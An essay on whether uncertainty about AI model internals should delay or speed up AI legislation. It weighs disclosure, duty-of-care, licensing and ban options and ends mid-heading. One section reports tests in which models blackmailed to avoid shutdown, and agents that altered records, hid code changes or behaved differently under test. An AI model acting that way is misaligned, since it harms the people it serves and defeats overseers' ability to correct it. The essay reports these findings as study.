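# Should scientific uncertainty about AI model internals delay or speed up AI legislation?

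## What is not known about AI models, and what lawmakers need to know

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that developers produce by training, a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the program's outputs fit a large body of examples. The most capable general-purpose models of their time, called frontier models, write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers can measure much of what these models do but can explain little of how they do it. Legislators in the United States, Europe and Asia have spent much of the 2020s deciding how to respond. Some people argue that, given this gap in understanding, parliaments should build expertise and legislate once the science has improved. Others argue that limited understanding of a powerful technology is a reason to act early.

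Hardly anyone disputes that the internals of AI models are poorly understood. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used those words, "poorly understood", for the inner workings of frontier systems (quoted in Insurance Journal, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence*, 2025). *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the plan's cuts to red tape but calls it unsettling that not even the designers of these systems fully understand them. The disagreement is over how lawmakers should respond. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench rules that do not work, while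 waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### Why a trained model is opaque

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so if a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, an auditor can find the line of code that caused the error. An auditor can't trace a trained model's error this way because the model has no such line.

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (the strengths of its connections), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. During training a computer feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer (for a language model, the word that actually came next in a text) and computes an error $L$. It then shifts every weight $w$ a little in the direction that shrinks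 the error. In the simplest form of the procedure,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The computer repeats this over enormous datasets, for billions or even trillions of weights.

That formula contains nothing about what a weight is for. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, and they can read every weight after training. But they lack a way to translate those numbers into reasons for the model's behaviour, which is hard because a model spreads any one fact or habit across a great many units. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us". Opacity means that people can observe a model's behaviour but cannot explain it from the model's internals,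 which are its weights and the computations that use them.

People in this debate often confuse opacity, which research reduces, with secrecy, which disclosure laws reduce. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, yet those models are as opaque as the rest. Conversely, a company may know exactly what data it trained on and decline to tell anyone.

Researchers study opaque models in two ways. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. Researchers have traced parts of the computation in selected cases, though Bengio and colleagues warn that the techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Behavioural evaluation tests a model by its outputs, without examining the internals. It includes standard question sets, exercises in which testers act as attackers, and checks after release. For example, OpenAI, the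 developer of ChatGPT, has AI models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, which can be a sign of misbehaviour by the model.

Fortune (2025) reported that some AI experts are not worried that models are opaque, because human minds are opaque too and people still rely on one another. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a driving examiner can assess a candidate without knowing anything about their neurons. But the examiner can draw on a century of experience with how people drive after passing the test, and nobody has a comparable record for a kind of model that appeared last spring.

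### Mechanism, behaviour and harm

People who say "we don't understand AI" may be expressing any of three uncertainties. The first is about mechanism, or how a model gets from a given input to a given output. The second is about behaviour, or what a model can or will do in untested conditions. The third is about harm, or what happens to people once the model is in use, and how often. An episode at Anthropic shows how independent these uncertainties can be.

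In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, some involving the threat of a shutdown. Models from many developers sometimes responded with blackmail, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company did not at first know the cause. Its researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make the model harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. The behavior might have spilled over from training in other skills. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about rogue machines.

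Their experiments suggested that the misbehaviour came from a gap in the earlier safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice in using software tools. Misbehaviour kept falling as reward-based training went on, which counts against the idea that the rewards had caused it. Extra training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misconduct in the tests, even though the stories did not deal specifically with blackmail. The model also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

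That answers part of the question of mechanism by identifying the stage of training that left the habit in place, but it does not trace the computation that leads a model to make a threat in the shutdown scenario. Developers often explain a model's behavior this way, from its history and without examining its internals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful personality, chiefly by comparing outputs. Researchers have sometimes examined the internals too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links broad misconduct after narrow training on bad examples to identifiable patterns inside the model.

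Explaining why models misbehaved did not remove the uncertainty about how they would behave. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of near copies of the test scenarios in which the AI refused to misbehave, but the misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training answers also gave ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3 percent. Training on near copies brought one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost to zero on blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the tests. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it. Other training carried over better to new situations, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. But in a follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers found AI agents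 in new simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same training work, Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative.

A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

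The 96 percent figure shows almost nothing about harm, because the dilemmas were fictional and the testers had built them to tempt the model. How much blackmail would occur in real offices depends on how many firms give an AI agent access to private messages, what supervisors see and what victims do, none of which is inside the model. Harm to real users is also hard to count. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release. It offered an early account of the cause and acknowledged a possible danger to mental health, but did not estimate how many people the update had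 hurt. A complete theory of GPT-4o's internals would not have supplied that number, but a good survey of users might have.

### What each kind of law requires a legislator to know

Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document or report, while substantive rules govern what developers may build, release or do with a system. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the difference with food law, where requiring a nutrition label is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. The paper argues that limited scientific evidence may justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules sooner. Legislators can also act without regulating anyone, by funding research.

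Lawmakers need less knowledge to fund research than to take other kinds of action. They only have to believe that a question matters and that money could help answer it, and the opacity of AI models is almost reason enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes this case for interpretability research. The Trump administration accepted the case for funding such research despite its hostility to regulation. Its plan recommended three steps to advance interpretability science, by the count of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Staff at IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed one of them, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

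To require disclosure, legislators need to know what information developers hold and who could use it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this stays private. The companies also have models in house that are stronger than the ones they sell. Advances in interpretability would not give legislators any of this information. Casper and colleagues list 15 disclosure measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. All of them can start before anyone has agreed on which risks are real. Some of the effort will be misdirected. For example, a registration rule based on computing power or training cost will sometimes cover a firm that poses little danger.

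A duty of care makes a developer answerable for failing to take reasonable precautions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Colorado enacted one for developers and deployers of AI systems. Legislators can leave "reasonable" undefined, but courts must then deal with the gaps in knowledge about AI models. Bengio and colleagues observe that harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for them. Tracing harms is even harder because no expert witness can show how a model's weights led to its output. A court can still consider what a careful developer would have tested and documented. Casper and colleagues propose that judges compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers, which doesn't require examining the model's internals.

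Uncertainty about how AI models behave matters most for licensing, because an official must decide before release whether a model is safe enough. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet offer such assurances for AI models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Opacity alone does not rule out approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved more than 800 medical devices with AI components. But a medical device has a stated use that a trial can imitate, while a general-purpose model's uses are not limited in this way. *Certified Safe* sets out seven steps that a government should take, or at least pursue, before licensing frontier models.

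A licensing authority also needs to know roughly how many applicants to expect. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, recalls that one team built a respectable chatbot, Vicuna, for about $300 by starting from a publicly available model, when building a leading model from scratch cost more than $100 million. If cheaply built models can keep up with expensive ones, a scheme designed for a handful of large companies will miss most developers. Macgillivray, a former Biden administration official, does not think such unknowns excuse delay. Congress set fuel-economy standards in 1975 without knowing whether carmakers could meet them, and real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022. However, Congress could measure miles per gallon, while there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

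Some bans require lawmakers to know almost nothing about AI models, and others require a great deal. A ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent requires no understanding of how models work, because the harm is already documented and the law can describe the forbidden act. A ban on building models above some level of ability would require lawmakers to make judgements about behaviour that nobody has yet observed, the damage it would do, and the benefits that people would forgo.

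"Delay" and "accelerate" thus mean different things from one act to the next:

| Act | If legislators delay | If legislators accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research | The knowledge they are waiting for arrives later | Some money goes to the wrong projects, but no developer has to change course |
| Requiring disclosure | They keep relying on what companies choose to publish | Companies file reports before anyone has settled what a good report contains |
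| Imposing a duty of care | Existing negligence and contract law still applies, with uncertain reach | Courts set a standard before engineers agree on good practice |
| Licensing | Developers release models on their own judgement | Officials approve or refuse models on tests that predict poorly |
| Banning | Harm continues, and some of it may be permanent | Useful work stops, perhaps for a danger that never existed |

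Past harms alone cannot show which of these errors is worse. Bommasani and colleagues argue that, because the science of testing AI is immature, policymakers should also draw on modelling, simulation and historical cases. Studying the arguments for waiting and for acting early clarifies their premises, such as how reversible a harm is, but does not establish whether those premises are true. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people tend to learn a technology's effects only after it has become harder to change. Economic models can show how the best date for a rule changes with the assumed costs and probabilities, but someone has to supply those assumptions. Earlier technologies provide real outcomes, though from a small and selective set of cases that resemble AI imperfectly. Laboratory work on model internals is the only one of these sources that can directly make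 models less opaque, but it offers the least evidence about harm. Bills and statutes show which uncertainties legislators treated as an obstacle. The record since the first laws passed can be used to test whether early rules produced the knowledge their supporters promised. That record covers only a few years.

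## The arguments for waiting and for acting early

Bengio and colleagues argue that the evidence dilemma arises because the abilities of general-purpose models change within months, while researchers need much longer to collect and assess evidence about the effects on society. They warn that acting on incomplete information may lead to "ineffective or even harmful interventions". They deliberately recommend no policy. Writers who do recommend one have mostly decided which worries them more, acting too early or waiting too long. Most of them set out their reasons in 2024 and 2025, around the time California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

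### Rules aimed at risks nobody has measured

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that legislators should keep existing law as the default until they understand the marginal risk of AI, which is roughly what AI adds to the dangers of earlier technology. He reasons that decades of accumulated policy already apply to every new computer system, and that rules against a poorly defined danger tend to fail and may weaken security, as when governments tried to regulate mathematics or to put back doors into phones and encryption.

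A lot depends on how marginal risk is defined. Casado describes it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, and gives internet worms as an example. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by 17 academics, defines it more broadly, as the additional risk that models pose compared with existing tools such as search engines. Suppose a model makes convincing scam messages ten times cheaper to write. Fraud is an old crime, so there may be nothing new to regulate under Casado's definition, but the marginal risk could be large under the academics' definition.

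The choice of baseline also affects how large a risk appears. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers measure a new model's marginal risk against existing models as well as other technologies. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent in total, but comparing each release with the one before it would show only a 5 percent increase.

Casado pointed to how little harm AI had done by December 2024. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security, and Casado knew of no deepfake that had meaningfully skewed the US presidential election. By February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, but could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from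 it.

The best reply to Casado is that outsiders can't measure marginal risk without information that companies hold and that existing law mostly lets them withhold. If legislators wait for that measurement, the companies that a new law would bind partly control its timing. Casado has acknowledged his interest, telling an audience, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Fortune, 2024). His firm, a16z, has kept much the same position. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* presents a roadmap for federal legislation in which existing law covers people who use AI to break the law, and any new statute has to define the marginal risk it addresses.

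Bronwyn Howell, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who studies the regulation of new technologies, bases her argument more directly on ignorance about models. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), she distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes well enough to manage them, from uncertainty, where they don't know what the outcomes are. She places generative models under uncertainty because they are complex and changeable, and because people use them inside social systems that nobody fully understands either. Risk management can only guard against harms that somebody has foreseen. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that lawmakers should write rules for particular uses and arrange compensation, possibly through insurance, for whatever goes wrong.

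Rules that address the wrong risk can also do damage. *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview, discusses the early rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of a motor car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for faster cars once it was gone.

Compensation works well when the victims are alive, can show who harmed them and face a defendant with enough money, but it works badly for the catastrophes that worry those who favor acting early. Insurance has the further problem that insurers set premiums from past losses. If the outcomes are as unknowable as Howell argues, an insurer knows about as little as a regulator, though it can cap its payouts. Howell also cites a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, which is tiny beside the number of uses,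 but the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a different argument for restraint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they apply this principle to forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricted people because of such a forecast would have to justify the forecast to them, for instance to developers who could no longer release their models openly. The justification could come from past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record, and Narayanan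 and Kapoor argue that AI forecasters have none of these.

Car insurers have records of many crashes by similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have looked to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

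A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, for a reason that Narayanan and Kapoor work out with a thought experiment. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, where all probabilities are equally common. One always reports the truth. The other does the same but never goes below a floor of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so a one-in-a-million danger comes out as one in a hundred. Their forecasts differ only on the small share $\varepsilon$ of events that fall below the floor. On the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, their averages differ by only about $\varepsilon^2$. Luck, meanwhile, makes the average over $N$ forecasts vary by roughly $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. The exaggeration becomes visible only when luck is much smaller than the gap:

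$$\sqrt{0.1/N} \ll \varepsilon^2, \quad \text{so} \quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8.$$

Each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is around a trillion.

Estimates of the risk vary widely, as one would expect given the uncertainty. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

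In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, responds that the principle about contested beliefs would rule out much existing law, and that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk from AI by splitting it into three steps that each have precedents: someone builds AI with abilities beyond those of humans, that AI ends up with goals at odds with ours, and it then displaces us. The precedents are that computers already beat people in narrow fields, existing AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, and humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

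Multiplying the three probabilities does not give a very informative answer. If a careful person could defend anything from 10 to 90 percent for each step, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent. Tokson's appeal to expert opinion has a similar weakness, because it rests on a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent, whereas most of the experts in the tournament gave far less. The precedents do make the danger reasonable to worry about, which may be enough for Tokson, who claims only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation.

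Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is more confident than their argument allows. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be sure that restrictions raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat uncertainty as a reason against restrictions because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political premise, and someone who thinks the burden belongs on whoever imposes a danger on other people can reject it without disputing the statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour government policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

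### How much evidence a costly law needs

Narayanan and 16 other academics made a more limited argument in the 2024 statement. They argued that people understand very little about how models work or what harm they may do, so a major law based on that understanding may do more harm than good. Policymakers considering "highly committal policy" should therefore hold the evidence of risk to a high standard. Bommasani and colleagues did not define "highly committal", and the effect of their argument depends almost entirely on which policies count. They asked for transparency, early warning systems, defences and more research on risks, and proposed four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk.

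Casper and colleagues replied that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. By some readings, researchers had already met the first one, because a public database and taxonomy of AI risks came out before the statement. They also objected that five of the 17 signatories, including a research vice-president at Meta and several company founders, had industry ties that the statement did not disclose. Their main complaint was that legislators may wait a long time if they require strong evidence before passing rules that would produce evidence.

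By July 2025 the group had moved a good way towards this view. All 17 signatories, joined by three more researchers, published a new position and this time listed outside posts and company ties. In 2024 they had treated disclosure mostly as a subject for further study. Now they asked lawmakers to act:

- Encourage developers to test models before release, with outside testers who explain the terms on which they worked.
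- Require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments.
- Monitor harms after release, with clear standards for who reports an incident and to whom.
- Protect independent researchers who test models in good faith, since the companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits.
- Strengthen defences outside the models, for example among suppliers of the materials needed to make a biological weapon.
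- Help scientists to reach agreement, including agreement on what they don't know.

They also acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used scientific doubt to hold off regulation. None of the six proposals is a licence or a ban, so the group has changed its mind about rules that produce evidence, but not visibly about costly restrictions. Its new position is common among researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, includes the view that governments could greatly help by setting up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

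### Choosing the least bad worst case

The case for acting early often relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson argues that maximin suits decisions in which nobody can calculate the odds and a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. On this view, AI fits that description, so legislators should regulate now instead of waiting for estimates of the odds.

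A small example with invented figures shows what the rule does. Welfare today is 0, and lawmakers can either restrict a new kind of model or allow it:

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 0 |
| Allow | −1,000 | +100 |

The worst outcome of restricting is 0 and the worst outcome of allowing is −1,000, so maximin favours restricting. It would still favour restricting if the benefit were a million instead of 100, and however unlikely the danger was, because maximin on its own compares only the worst outcomes.

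The answer changes when losing a benefit would also be a disaster. Suppose a pandemic might come that only the new model could stop. If it came, restricting the model would lead to −1,000 and allowing it to 0. Both options then have the same worst case, so maximin favours neither. If the pandemic were slightly worse, maximin would favour allowing the model. The recommendation therefore depends on which catastrophes the analysis includes. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers judged that the lost benefits would probably outweigh the harms, but that judgement requires the sort of estimate that maximin is meant to avoid.

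A related rule, minimax regret, does count lost benefits. A choice's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have, and the rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, allowing the model risks a regret of 1,000 and restricting it risks 100, so under this rule lawmakers should restrict it. If the benefit were more than 1,000, they should allow it.

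*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) extends this to dangers that nobody can describe. It adds a residual state $r$ to the list of possibilities, to stand for unknown unknowns, and gives each state a weight $\mu$. The cautious option is the better one when

$$\mu(r)\,\delta > R,$$

where $\delta$ is the most that the risky option could cost in the residual state compared with the cautious one, and $R$ is the largest weighted regret that caution could cause in the states people can describe. If $\delta$ is 1,000 and $R$ is 100, caution wins as soon as the unknown gets a weight above 0.1. Precaution follows from the formula only when somebody is willing to supply that weight and a bound on the damage.

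People may supply bad estimates. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a regulator who dramatically overestimates the chance or severity of a catastrophe and therefore delays the use of AI. The calculation by Narayanan and Kapoor implies that such an error would be hard to detect, because exaggeration of a rare event's probability would almost never show up in a forecaster's record.

These disputes matter much less for cheap rules. Suppose a rule costs 1 and reduces the loss in the dangerous case from 1,000 to 900. Maximin and minimax regret both favour it, and so does an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits if the chance of danger is above 1 percent. The methods lead to different choices mainly for expensive rules, such as a ban on development. Tokson applies the argument to SB 1047, describing it as a set of basic safety requirements and a small step.

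### Precaution in international law

Environmental lawyers have long worked with a related idea, the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this principle already obliges states to regulate AI. They reason that experts generally agree the risk of human extinction is above zero, though they disagree on its size, and that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, which binds states even without a treaty on AI. They add that the right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from threats to their lives. They consider the obligation unmet because the EU's AI Act and similar laws deal with narrower risks.

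The legal premise is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if a court accepted the obligation, a state would not necessarily have to license or limit frontier models. A government that funded research and required incident reports could argue that it had taken precautions.

Critics often attack a stricter version of the principle. In the Pethokoukis and Howell interview, Howell describes it as a rule that permits a new technology only if somebody can guarantee that it will do no harm, or only under tested conditions that keep harm below a set level. Nobody could give such a guarantee for a model they can't explain, so under that version opacity alone would keep every frontier model off the market. Druzin and colleagues use a version that merely removes one excuse for delay. But Howell's objection that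 uncertainty is "a two-sided thing" applies to both versions, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as a death from a disease that the delayed model would have helped to cure.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to act early that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. They study AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts in which small faults can spread into large failures. In such systems, the case for strong intervention can weaken with time even as knowledge improves. Closing borders at the start of an epidemic may stop a disease that officials know little about, but it is pointless once the disease is everywhere, even if they understand it much better by then. A flaw in a widely used foundation model could spread similarly through the products that other firms have built on it.

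The comparison works well for harms that spread quickly, but less well for harms that accumulate slowly or that a developer can fix with an update. Governments facing epidemics also already had some experience of how infections spread and the harm closures cause. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the danger of locking in early mistakes and recommend rules that lawmakers revise as they learn.

### Process rules and their price

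Casper and colleagues rest their case for early process rules on two premises: that such rules usually burden developers much less than substantive rules do, and that they produce the information whose absence people give as a reason for waiting. They also checked how far seven jurisdictions had adopted their 15 measures by February 2025:

| Objective | Brazil | Canada | China | EU | South Korea | UK | US |
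|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government AI institute | Part* | Yes | Part* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part* |
| 3. Intended uses and basic facts | Part* | No | Part | Yes | Part | No | No |
| 4. Internal risk assessment | Yes* | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Independent risk assessment | No | No | Part | Part | Part | No | No |
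| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Part* | No | Part | Yes | Part | No | No |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8. Description of security measures | No | No | Part | Yes | No | No | No |
| 9. Report of computing power used | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Part* |
| 10. Description of shutdown procedures | Yes* | No | No | Part | No | No | No |
| 11. Documents open to public and authorities | No | No | Part | Part | Part | No | No |
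| 12. Courts may compare firms' documents | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | No |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 15. Incident reporting | Yes* | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

An asterisk marks a measure that a government or legislature had proposed but not enacted. The EU had nine of the 15 in full, while Canada, the UK and the US each had only a government institute. Measures added since then include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

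Casper and colleagues expect record-keeping requirements to change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use what they wrote in court. Companies have lost cases over such records, including one against Ford that the paper cites. If the law requires every developer to keep records that courts and the public can read, a careful firm benefits from having good ones.

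The claim that all this is cheap has less support. Casper and colleagues say that the burdens are lighter than those of substantive rules and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments, but they give no cost figures. Registration probably costs a large firm very little. Independent assessment is a heavier burden, because outsiders need time with the model before release and access that a company may have good reasons to limit, such as the model's security. Promises from three rich companies are also weak evidence of what a small one could afford. In the Pethokoukis and Howell interview, Howell suspects that compliance costs will leave only the largest firms in business.

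Some of the measures cost developers little because they require little. The objective on shutdown procedures requires a developer to document whether it has any, so a firm without a procedure could comply by saying so. Pressure to adopt one would have to come from people who read the documents, but in February 2025 no jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare firms' records or given the public and authorities full access to them. It is also unclear how well these practices work once companies adopt them. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that AI risk management reduces harm in the real world, partly because few incidents are reported.

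Another worry is that process rules lead to substantive ones, since officials may want more restrictions as they learn more. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen and see nothing wrong with it, because legislators would then be acting on evidence. A company that expects the evidence to be misread will be more concerned.

### What counts as evidence

Critics of "evidence-based" policy suspect it sets a standard that nobody can meet for an opaque technology. Whether they are right depends on what legislators accept as evidence.

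Advocates of waiting could end up waiting indefinitely if they required an explanation of how a model's computations produce a dangerous behaviour, because those computations are opaque. None of them states the requirement in that form. Bommasani and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they called a comprehensive understanding of AI risks the necessary foundation of effective policy and listed how models function among the things people barely understand.

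If legislators insist on observed harm before acting, the opacity of AI models does not stop them from getting evidence of frequent harms. Police and victims can document scams and fake sexual images without examining a model's internals. For rare disasters, the evidence comes with the disaster itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986 on its tenth launch. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety. If every flight carried the same risk $p$, the chance of nine successes in a row would be $(1-p)^9$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about 28 percent. So the clean record could not rule out a failure rate of one flight in four. Similarly, a model's first few months of use without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare failures, although millions of uses can provide a lot of evidence about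 common ones.

Legislators can also accept forecasts, simulations and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues counts all of these as evidence, and economic policymakers have long relied on forecasts. By this broad standard, opacity makes evidence weaker and easier to dispute, but not impossible to obtain. Opacity also leaves room for bias in what researchers choose to measure. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which language models that had stopped making openly hostile remarks about a group still associated that group with worse things. They also cite a review which found that many safety tests mostly measured a model's general ability.

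### Agreeing on the response in advance

People who disagree about when the evidence will come can still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then rule commits a government or company to a specific action if specific evidence appears. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers and policymakers draw up a blueprint matching conditions, such as a particular model ability or a documented harm, to responses. In 2025, the group pointed out that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already work this way.

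Bengio and colleagues count 12 AI companies that published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks commit the company to stricter safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Kolt and colleagues found that prominent government frameworks can adapt to new information but do not specify which information would trigger a change. They don't always consider this a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail in complex systems.

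For an opaque model, the most important part of a rule is the wording of its trigger, the condition that brings the rule into effect. If the trigger is a test showing that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, the rule may never take effect, because a model may do worse in a test than in real use, as researchers have observed in experiments. Several developers used a different trigger in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

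A trigger of that kind puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, so it has to be narrow to be workable. A company can test whether a model helps with a particular class of weapon, and can add protection when the results are unclear. It can't rule out every kind of serious harm in the same way, so a law that required this before release would amount to a ban.

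## Collingridge's dilemma and his answer to it

An if-then rule helps only if a government can still change the technology when the evidence arrives. David Collingridge thought that by then it often could not. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he starts from the idea that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted from the book in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

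Collingridge's example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design and use, but could not have predicted its effects on the air or social life. In a House of Lords debate on motor cars that July, a peer reported a Royal Commission's view that dust from cars was a real nuisance to people living beside the roads, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1908). The Commission suggested changing the cars, treating the road surface or regulating speed. These were sensible remedies for the harm people could see, but they did not address the harms that came later.

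Collingridge called the late stage entrenchment. Other technologies and habits develop around the new one, so changing it means changing them too. A country that wants fewer cars has to deal with the suburbs people built because they had cars. Money also makes change harder, especially where a technology comes in large units that take years to build and need special infrastructure. Organised interests grow as well. Firms and agencies commission experts who share their commitments, and competitors race to improve the same design instead of trying others.

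### The energy planners' circle

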